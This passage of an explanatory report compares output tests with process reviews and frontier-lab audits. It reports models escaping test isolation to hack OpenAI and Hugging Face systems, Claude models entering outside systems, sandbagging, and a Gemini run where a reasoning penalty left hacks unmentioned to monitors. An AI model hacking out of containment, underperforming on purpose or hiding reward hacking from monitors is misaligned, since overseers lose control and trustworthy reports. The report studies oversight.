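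*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) also calls for evaluation based on effects on users and society, partly because models keep changing. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) argues for focusing audits on the finished application, where people can observe and measure the risks.

The Barcelona audit partly supports this, since being left off a shortlist affects a real person. But Eticas's most alarming audit is evidence against it. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a system in a Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children to find those whose rights are at risk. The model instead predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. Its developers chose that target because it was the easiest of five to predict. Many children suffer serious harm without ever entering such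 a programme, so the model learns to overlook them. It also scores 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data contained none.

These are design faults, and the auditors found them because the funder had given them broad access to the data. If they had looked only at outcomes for the children the system flagged, they might have seen that something was wrong without learning what. The children the state never noticed would have been missing from the outcome data too.

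Another finding came from an ordinary output test, in which the developers reported a ranking score of 0.94. This means that a child who was later separated had a 94% chance of ranking above one who wasn't. At the threshold for raising an alert, however, the model identified only 73% of the children who were separated. Separation is also rare, affecting about three children in 1,000, or 300 in a group of 100,000. If the system flags the 5,000 children in that group with the highest scores, it identifies 219 of the 300, and about 96% of its alerts are for children who stay with their families. Some of those children may well need help, but a caseworker who hears only "0.94" will expect far more of the alerts to be for children who are later separated.

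Eticas also audited Robot Laura, which warns staff in Brazilian hospitals that a patient may be getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right for 67.9% of the men it flagged and 39.3% of the women. Comparing predictions with patients' outcomes is closer to evaluating impact, but it isn't the same, because if a nurse responds to a warning and saves the patient, the test may count the warning as a false alarm. To measure the system's impact, an evaluator would need to know how similar patients fare without it.

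Galdon Clavell and Magaard's advice is broader than their slogan. They also want evaluators to examine the institution around a system, because a landslide warning is little use if nobody can get it to the village. Eticas, however, sells audits and is asking funders to make independent evaluation compulsory. Outsiders also can't check its account of the child-welfare system, because the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report.

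### What each method would have missed

The table sorts the main problems in these cases by whether an output test or a process review (interviews and documents alone) could have found them.

| Problem | Output test | Process review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wanted the tagging tool | Would miss it | Would find it by asking users |
| The child-welfare model predicts separation and not harm | Would miss it if the test used the same target | Would find it |
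| The agency kept no record of searches or rejections | Would miss it | Would find it |
| A medical summary omits a vital fact | Would find it if the scoring gave that fact enough weight | Would miss it |
| Women are less often shortlisted for full-time jobs | Would find it if the tester separated full-time from part-time jobs | Would miss it |
| Warnings about young women are less often right | Would find it if the tester separated patients by age and sex | Would miss it |

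Output tests missed, or would have missed, mistakes about what a system was for. The tagging tool could have chosen the right tag every time and still been a waste of money. The child-welfare model did well on the measure its developers reported, but it was predicting the wrong thing, and making it more accurate would not have fixed that.

A process review would have missed how often a system failed and whom it failed. In Barcelona, a reviewer who read the agency's procedures could have learned that analysts were able to discriminate without anyone noticing, but not that women did worse for full-time jobs and slightly better for part-time ones. Likewise, the hospital could have had excellent procedures for checking its summaries while the software kept leaving out polyps.

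As with the missing questions about students, an output test finds these faults only if the tester knows which facts and groups matter, and a process review can supply that knowledge. Output tests can also help process reviews. Nobody can now explain the gap in Barcelona's shortlists, because the agency never recorded its searches. If a process review in 2017 had led the agency to record them, an auditor five years later could have tested whether the searches caused the gap.

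## What frontier developers disclose and what outsiders check

An agency can assess its own chatbot carefully, but it can't inspect the company that trained the underlying language model. It has to rely on what the company publishes and what outsiders have been able to check. Most outside checks so far have tested models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation at frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the state of the art.

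Under the paper's proposal, private auditors would get access to confidential information, verify a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably gain from more demand for audits.

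### Risks that a model test can miss

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of customers' data or of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

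Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. It deliberately leaves out gradual changes to society, so these audits wouldn't address the danger that staff who rely on AI lose the skills to check it.

Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges the whole from a part. These errors can happen in four ways. An auditor may examine the best-known product while a less guarded version runs inside the company. The company may add a tool or relax a filter after the audit, so that the system in use is no longer the one tested. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm when other software links many of its actions together. Finally, the company may protect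 its public product well but its training servers badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards.

Events in 2026 have supported this argument. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments. Tests of these companies' public products could not have shown that the companies were bad at containing their models, though they could have shown that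 the models were good at hacking.

Auditors would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware matters because unexplained use of computing power may point to a training run the company hasn't disclosed. Governance matters because knowing who wrote a document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident the auditors are and how much they have taken on trust. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

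| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
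| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to get past the safeguards, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people. They can find abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They can't tell whether staff follow the documents, and they would miss a model that the company didn't mention. Their conclusions apply to one system and soon go out of date.

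At **AAL-2**, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its release checklists and decision records, and ask staff how decisions really get made. They check that the model they tested is the one customers use, and look for sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. This should expose sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

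At AAL-3, auditors can look into anything, and they review major decisions as the company makes them. With adequate records of computing use, they should detect any major concealed training run. Someone other than the audited company has to pay them. The company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others, and they could overlook a weakness that nobody in the industry knows about.

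**AAL-4** is for cases where a rich and determined company may be trying to cheat. Several teams work independently, special hardware confirms what ran on it, and whistleblowers earn rewards for reporting unaccounted-for computing. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new way of cheating.

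Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They put the best practice of late 2025 at AAL-1, citing as an example METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult at the time, and AAL-4 infeasible.

The assurance levels should stop people from treating a three-week test of one model as proof that its developer's practices are safe. But they measure the auditor's confidence in its findings, not the company's safety. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a customer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement still has to read the findings.

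Kim and colleagues' rating system is weak when companies withhold evidence. To address this problem, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst if a company refuses access without good reason, as they say financial auditing standards allow.

The date for AAL-2 has passed, and at least one company is trying something similar. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment (whether they do what people intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover on-site work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. These features resemble AAL-2, but the announced assessments don't cover the whole company, and three of the four assessors employ people who helped write the audit proposal.

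### What developers publish about themselves

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's test results and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that the cards published up to December 2025 differed widely in what they disclosed about outside testing. Many left out the methods, and some didn't name the testers. Outside assessments focused on what models could do and, increasingly, what they tended to do, but few covered how the developer managed risk.

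In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored how thoroughly 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems explained their evaluations, from 0 for no explanation to 2 for a full account. The reports dated from 2023 to early 2025, and some were by developers and others by outsiders.

| What the report should explain | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
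| Who reviewed the work, and how to get it corrected | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and computing they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports disclosed nothing about access, and 17 disclosed nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The 17 include all seven reports by outside evaluators, so independence alone didn't make the reporting better. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for that item. The models described in the reports are now old.

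OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, connects test results to action, which the guidance on benchmark tests mostly does not do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. But OpenAI both defined the level and decided that the model had reached it.

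Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration, because AI systems behave less predictably than aircraft.

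By November OpenAI was reporting safety cases as part of its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by company staff, and release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That autumn, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

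The 35-second figure is a process claim that an auditor could check by ordering a halt and timing it, but the public can only take OpenAI's word for it. It is harder to tell whether the reviews between stages are serious. A company can require a review and then rush it, and only someone with access to staff and internal messages would know. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported from company emails that OpenAI had ignored security concerns from staff months before the Hugging Face incident.

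Two scorecards compare developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, a year after the previous one, partly because the researchers had changed the questions and added companies. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people used their models after release. For the AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, experts grade companies on areas including governance and risk assessment. No company got more than a C+ in its December 2025 edition. Both editions are a year old and rely mainly on what companies choose to reveal, so neither can replace an audit.

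### Recording the conditions behind a score

Staufer and colleagues took their six items from a template for an *audit card*, which evaluators would publish with their results or add to a system card. On the card, evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions, acknowledge the limits of their findings and specify when a result would no longer be valid, for instance if the benefits vendor switches to a different language model.

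An *evaluation card* focuses on the score itself. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers published results and places each in a five-level hierarchy: a family of benchmarks, a collection, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in one 500-item version of that test.

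The card has four kinds of warning. They cover whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete its documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether other sources got a different result. Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template.
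- Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, developers supplied none of these settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%.
- 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one source.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The last figure comes from the small share of results that more than one organisation had reported, so it may not hold for the rest. It is still worrying, because readers cannot tell which of two conflicting scores to believe when neither report gives its settings.

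The software builds evaluation cards from existing material, so nobody has to fill in another form. That makes the cards more likely to be adopted, but it also limits what they cover. Decisions made before a test, such as who chooses the questions, are seldom published, and Reuel and colleagues leave most of them to other records. An audit card can cover those decisions if evaluators are willing to write one.

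### What the EU's code of practice adds

Some developers have agreed to do more than publish scores. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

The chapter requires model evaluations, and a good deal besides. A company that signs has to:

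- decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and what it will do if a model exceeds it
- protect its model weights from theft
- make particular people responsible for managing risk, and give them enough money and staff
- avoid retaliating against employees who raise concerns
- monitor a model after release, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm
- send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release

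The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and can't find any. These evaluators test the model, but the code doesn't require them to audit the whole company, so they might never learn that it had been ignoring its own staff.

Brundage and colleagues found that the code fully covers three of their four categories of risk (misuse, unintended behaviour and information security) and partly covers the fourth, social harms. The companies' own policies fully cover only information security. But most of what a company writes under the code goes to the AI Office, so the county agency would see little of it.

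### The White House accord

American developers made a similar but much shorter set of promises on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It runs to two pages. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

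1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop models hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
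4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is mostly about process. The auditor checks the company's controls, whereas most outside evaluators so far have tested models. In that respect the accord is close to what Brundage and colleagues wanted. But its reported wording omits both the theft of model weights and emotional dependence on chatbots. It also doesn't specify how long an audit should last or how much access the auditor needs, so a company could probably satisfy the accord with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

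The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced several after meeting with the companies, a list that now includes SpaceX in place of xAI. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

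The auditors must therefore be hired a month before the standards are due. This order makes some sense because the audit need not start when the auditor is hired, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could spend January arranging access, but if she also helps write the standards, she will later be judging her own work. The board committee may hold its first meeting on compliance before any auditor has reported.

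A more serious problem is that these standards are internal to each company. If one company required that staff be able to halt a model within 35 seconds and another allowed an hour, both could pass, because both sets of controls would be operating as intended. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing needs meaningful standards that companies have strong incentives to meet. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards and best practices, but the December dates don't include any.

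The December statement also describes the auditor's job differently. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes it as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the first layer, monitoring is the company's responsibility, and the auditor is supposed to check how well the company does it. An outsider who ran a few model tests each month might satisfy the December wording without looking at the controls. None of the dated commitments involves publishing what the auditors find.

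### Whether a voluntary start is good enough

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that offers AI assurance, welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A customer might also mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and outside review of their work.

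Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, which would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly. Established firms have an interest in rules that favour accredited assessors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong, and Brundage and colleagues, most of whom don't sell audits, want similar safeguards.

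Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who isn't an auditor. Pascal goes further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The signatories' main defence of the text they signed is that it is only a beginning. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start that the whole industry could agree on. The text itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. OpenAI similarly argues that government policy should adopt agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities and experience grow. Brundage and colleagues give this approach some support,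 observing that early norms about access and disclosure can shape later regulation. They also warn that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear costs that their competitors avoid.

The argument for starting now and improving later is reasonable for test methods, which are changing so fast that a law specifying them in 2026 could easily choose the wrong ones. The argument is weaker for leaving out rules on auditor independence, because financial auditors have had such rules for decades. The companies could disclose who their auditors are, what else those auditors sell them and what the audits will cover without waiting for better test methods.

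## Whether good process goes with good results

The White House accord, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act all call for companies to follow particular processes. This takes money and staff time, which are well spent only if companies that follow these processes end up with better systems. Kim and colleagues assume that they do, but say they have not tried to show it. They treat process and outcomes as "complementary but incomplete signals" of a system's quality.

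The evidence needed depends on the decision. A county agency choosing between two vendors needs only a correlation. If good engineers tend both to keep good records and to build good chatbots, the records will help the agency choose. A regulator who orders every vendor to keep such records needs to know that record-keeping *causes* better chatbots, because otherwise the order will improve the weaker vendors' records without improving their chatbots.

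### The arguments and the replies

The main argument for process evidence is that nobody can test everything. Suppose eligibility for food assistance depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a household, such as whether anyone in it is a student or is self-employed. That makes 1,024 kinds of household, and the vendor's 500 questions can't cover even half of them. A reviewer who asks how the vendor chose the 500 can learn which kinds it left out.

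The reviewer still doesn't know what the chatbot tells those households. Writing more questions would help where the facts can be listed, but not with mistakes made before there was anything to test, such as choosing the wrong target for the child-welfare model.

Harm can also occur when each part of a system works as intended. Rismani and colleagues draw this point from safety engineering, which treats safety as a product of how technical, human and organisational parts interact. The chatbot could quote the right rule and the caseworker could pass it on accurately, but a student might still give up because the online form rejects her before she reaches the exemption. Noticing this problem requires someone to look at the whole system.

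But the same example counts against process evidence, because a careful team could have built every part of that arrangement. Defenders can fairly answer that they only claimed a good process gives better results on average. They would also expect a good process to include monitoring, which should reveal that students are giving up, but that evidence would come from results in use.

The other objection is that companies can produce documents for show. If a contract depends on a record of consultation, the easiest way to win it is to write the record without consulting anyone. Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal procedures to look legitimate and keep them separate from the actual work, which sociologists call *decoupling*. Language models have made this easier, since a vendor could use one to draft plausible answers to all 112 items of AI Verify in an afternoon.

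Assessors can make good process harder to fake by interviewing several people separately, asking for emails written at the time or testing a control themselves, but companies will learn what assessors look for. The more buyers rely on a process check, the more reason weak vendors have to pass it, so a correlation between passing and good results found before anyone relied on the check may not last.

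These arguments are all reasonable, but how often companies fake a good process and how much a sincere one helps can only be learned from data on systems whose process and results are both known.

### Medical devices with and without clinical studies

Some of the best data on AI products come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through its 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to test it prospectively on people. Some manufacturers report a clinical study anyway, so researchers can check whether their devices are recalled less often than those without one.

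*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 cleared devices, 60 of which had been recalled at least once. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The estimate adjusts for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

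Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, mostly the same ones, and got a weaker result. The raw figures look striking:

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Most of the difference disappeared once they adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device, the modelled chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The intervals are about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, respectively, so the data are compatible with no difference.

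One reason may be hardware, which can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combine software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of the standalone software. But Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much by including user-reported problems with each device in their model. If skipping the clinical study leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to a recall, then adjusting for them removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

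Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch too early. Their devices may also be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. A device that has never been recalled may be safe, or it may have faults that nobody has checked for. Studies of patient outcomes would be a better measure, but they are scarce. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the overwhelming majority of cleared devices have no linked prospective study of whether patients do better.

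Neither study can establish cause, because a manufacturer that pays for a clinical study probably does other things well too. Both also concern only one step in development, which is itself a test. At most, they support testing a product in realistic conditions before selling it, and they provide no evidence on policies, responsibility charts or records of consultation.

### Careless development and inflated scores

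Research on formulas that predict what will happen to a patient offers a closer match to a process check. These formulas are mostly simple regression models, very different from a chatbot, but later researchers have tested hundreds of them on new patients. Reviewers can also use a tool called PROBAST to grade how carefully each one was developed. Its 20 questions include whether there were enough patients for the number of variables and how the developers handled missing data. Reviewers answer them from the published paper, without running the model.

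Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, did this for 18 models that predict recovery from brain injury, which other researchers had validated 245 times. They measured performance with the kind of ranking score that the child-welfare developers reported, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These are the median scores:

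| Risk of bias in development | In the original study | In new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Unclear | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| High | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Retel Helmrich and colleagues express the change as a share of the original score's distance above chance (0.50), so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is a loss of 50%. After some adjustment, the high-risk models did 32 percentage points worse than the low-risk ones on that scale, with an interval from 15 to 48. They conclude that poor methods lead to poorer performance in new patients.

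The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the process check was good at predicting how far to trust the developers' own figure but poor at predicting which model would work best. The carelessly and carefully developed models scored almost the same in new patients (0.79 and 0.80), but the original score for the carelessly developed ones was much too high. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the models were tested on different groups of patients and only two of the ten development studies had a low risk of bias.

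Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, found the same pattern in a much larger collection of 556 heart disease models and 1,147 validations. The median loss was 11.7% for models at high risk of bias and 0.9% for those at low risk. But 95% of the models were high-risk, so the rating is little use for choosing between them. The setting mattered at least as much as the methods. Models lost 3.7% when the new patients closely resembled the original ones and 17.2% when the resemblance was distant.

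Part of this link is probably causal. A model fitted to too few patients will learn accidental features of those patients, which raises its score on them but doesn't help with anyone else. The benefits agency therefore has reason to discount the vendor's 92% when it learns that the vendor's own engineers wrote the questions. But a rival with better paperwork doesn't necessarily have a better chatbot.

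### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Google has since published a case in which knowing how a model was trained changes the meaning of a measurement. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning.

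Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who saw only the first figure would wrongly conclude that the model was behaving much better.

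The 61% is the fall in telltale words. Honesty fell less, with the share of hacks that the model mentioned dropping by a little over a quarter, from 88.8% to 63.6%. A monitor that looked for those words would therefore have been misled even more than one that read each passage for its meaning.

Google also had some evidence about the cause. In a comparable run after "thought visibility was removed", which presumably means the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this was one small run that wasn't part of any production model.

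An auditor who asked whether any penalty had affected the model's reasoning would have known not to trust the falling word count. But the analysts also examined the solutions, and this output test was enough to detect the rise in hacking. It couldn't explain why the word count had fallen, or show developers that a future penalty might have the same effect. The case is good evidence that a particular mistake in training can spoil a particular measurement, but it doesn't show whether a company with an AI policy and a risk committee makes fewer such mistakes.

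### Operating theatres, hospitals and factories

Other fields have studied for decades whether good process goes with good results. Their findings apply to AI only by analogy, because surgeons repeat similar operations every week and learn within days how the patient is doing, whereas an agency may buy one chatbot in five years.

The most famous case is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, with nearly 4,000 patients in each period. Urbach and colleagues (2014) did the same for 101 hospitals in Ontario, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced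 the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order.

| Study | Deaths without checklist | Deaths with checklist | Complications without | Complications with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight countries | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

Deaths nearly halved in the first study. In Ontario, deaths fell slightly, but this could easily have been chance, with an interval running from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. In Norway, the fall in complications was too large to be chance, but the fall in deaths could have been.

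The most likely explanation for the difference is how hospitals used the checklist. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and researchers worked with local teams to introduce it. Ontario's government made hospitals report publicly how often they used it, and almost all reported near-perfect use within months. In a commentary on the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams were probably not really using it. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes without anyone else stopping to listen. If Leape was right, this was performative compliance across the province, and nearly all the hospitals would have got full marks on a process check based on their own reports.

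The results may also differ because Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent and the researchers relied on administrative records, which miss many complications. The first study had no comparison group either, so some of its improvement may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. The Norwegian study has the strongest design of the three, but it covered only two hospitals.

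Hospital accreditation is more like an AI framework, because assessors examine a whole organisation against hundreds of standards. Lam and colleagues (2018) used records of more than four million older patients to compare American hospitals accredited by private bodies with hospitals inspected by state agencies. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the state-inspected ones. For surgical patients, the figure was 2.4% at both. The state-inspected hospitals had also passed a review, so the study compares two kinds of review and can't show what would happen without any.

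Salmon and colleagues (2003) reported a rarer kind of evidence, a randomised trial in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, that assigned 20 public hospitals to either an accreditation programme or a comparison group. In about two years, average compliance with the programme's standards rose from 38% to 76% in the accreditation group and barely changed in the comparison group. Yet of the separate indicators of quality, only nurses' opinions of the care clearly improved, so measuring compliance alone would have made the programme look much more successful. The trial was small, and the benefits may have needed longer to reach patients.

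Research on the management-system certificates most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 is more encouraging. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, in the United States. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than others, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated its value. After allowing for this, they estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. However, injuries are easy to recognise, and employers have to record many of them. An AI vendor can't work steadily to reduce wrong answers unless someone counts them.

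### A study that would settle the question for AI

Nobody seems to have run an AI equivalent of the South African trial, in which organisations are randomly assigned to use a framework or not and someone else measures the results. The experiments comparing engineers with and without a datasheet measured only what the engineers noticed, and Kim and colleagues' pilots had no comparison group. The benefits chatbot can illustrate what a proper study would involve.

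Researchers would recruit county agencies that were considering buying a chatbot and, before any had signed a contract, randomly assign some to use a process framework. The framework may do the most good by stopping bad projects, and a comparison of only the chatbots that launched would miss that benefit. The researchers should measure outcomes that every agency has, with or without a chatbot, such as how long applications take and how many contain errors.

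One group of agencies would carry on as usual. A second would get money and help to test outputs thoroughly, and a third would get the same amount to divide between tests and a process framework. Without the second group, any improvement in the third might only be due to the extra money and attention. The people who measure the results should work from the agencies' records and not know which group an agency is in. Others should sit in on some meetings to see whether staff are using the framework. The Ontario researchers had no such observations, so they couldn't tell whether the checklist didn't work or staff hadn't used it.

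The study would have to be large. Suppose agencies' average processing times have a standard deviation of six days, and the framework shortens them by three days. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 15.7 × (6 ÷ 3)² ≈ 63 agencies. If the researchers adjusted for each agency's earlier processing times, and these had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, about 32 per group would be enough. But if the framework saved only a day and a half, they would need four times as many. They would also have to follow the agencies for perhaps two years, during which vendors would replace the underlying language models several times. These changes would happen in every group, so they would add noise but not favour any group.

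Agencies might object to being left out. The researchers could eventually give the framework to all of them in random order, as in Norway, but would then lose the long-term comparison.

This design can't work for frontier developers, because six companies are too few to divide into groups. But within a company, researchers could assign individual training runs or product teams at random. Google's pair of runs is a very small version of this, and it produced clearer evidence about cause and effect than anything in the studies of medical recalls.

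The EU's AI Act may allow a cheaper but weaker comparison. Its duties for high-risk AI will apply to systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products, such as industrial machinery. During those months, only the first group will have to comply. This would be far from a randomised trial, because the two groups differ in many other ways and companies will prepare before their deadlines. Researchers would need to start recording incidents and errors in both groups well before the first deadline in December 2027.
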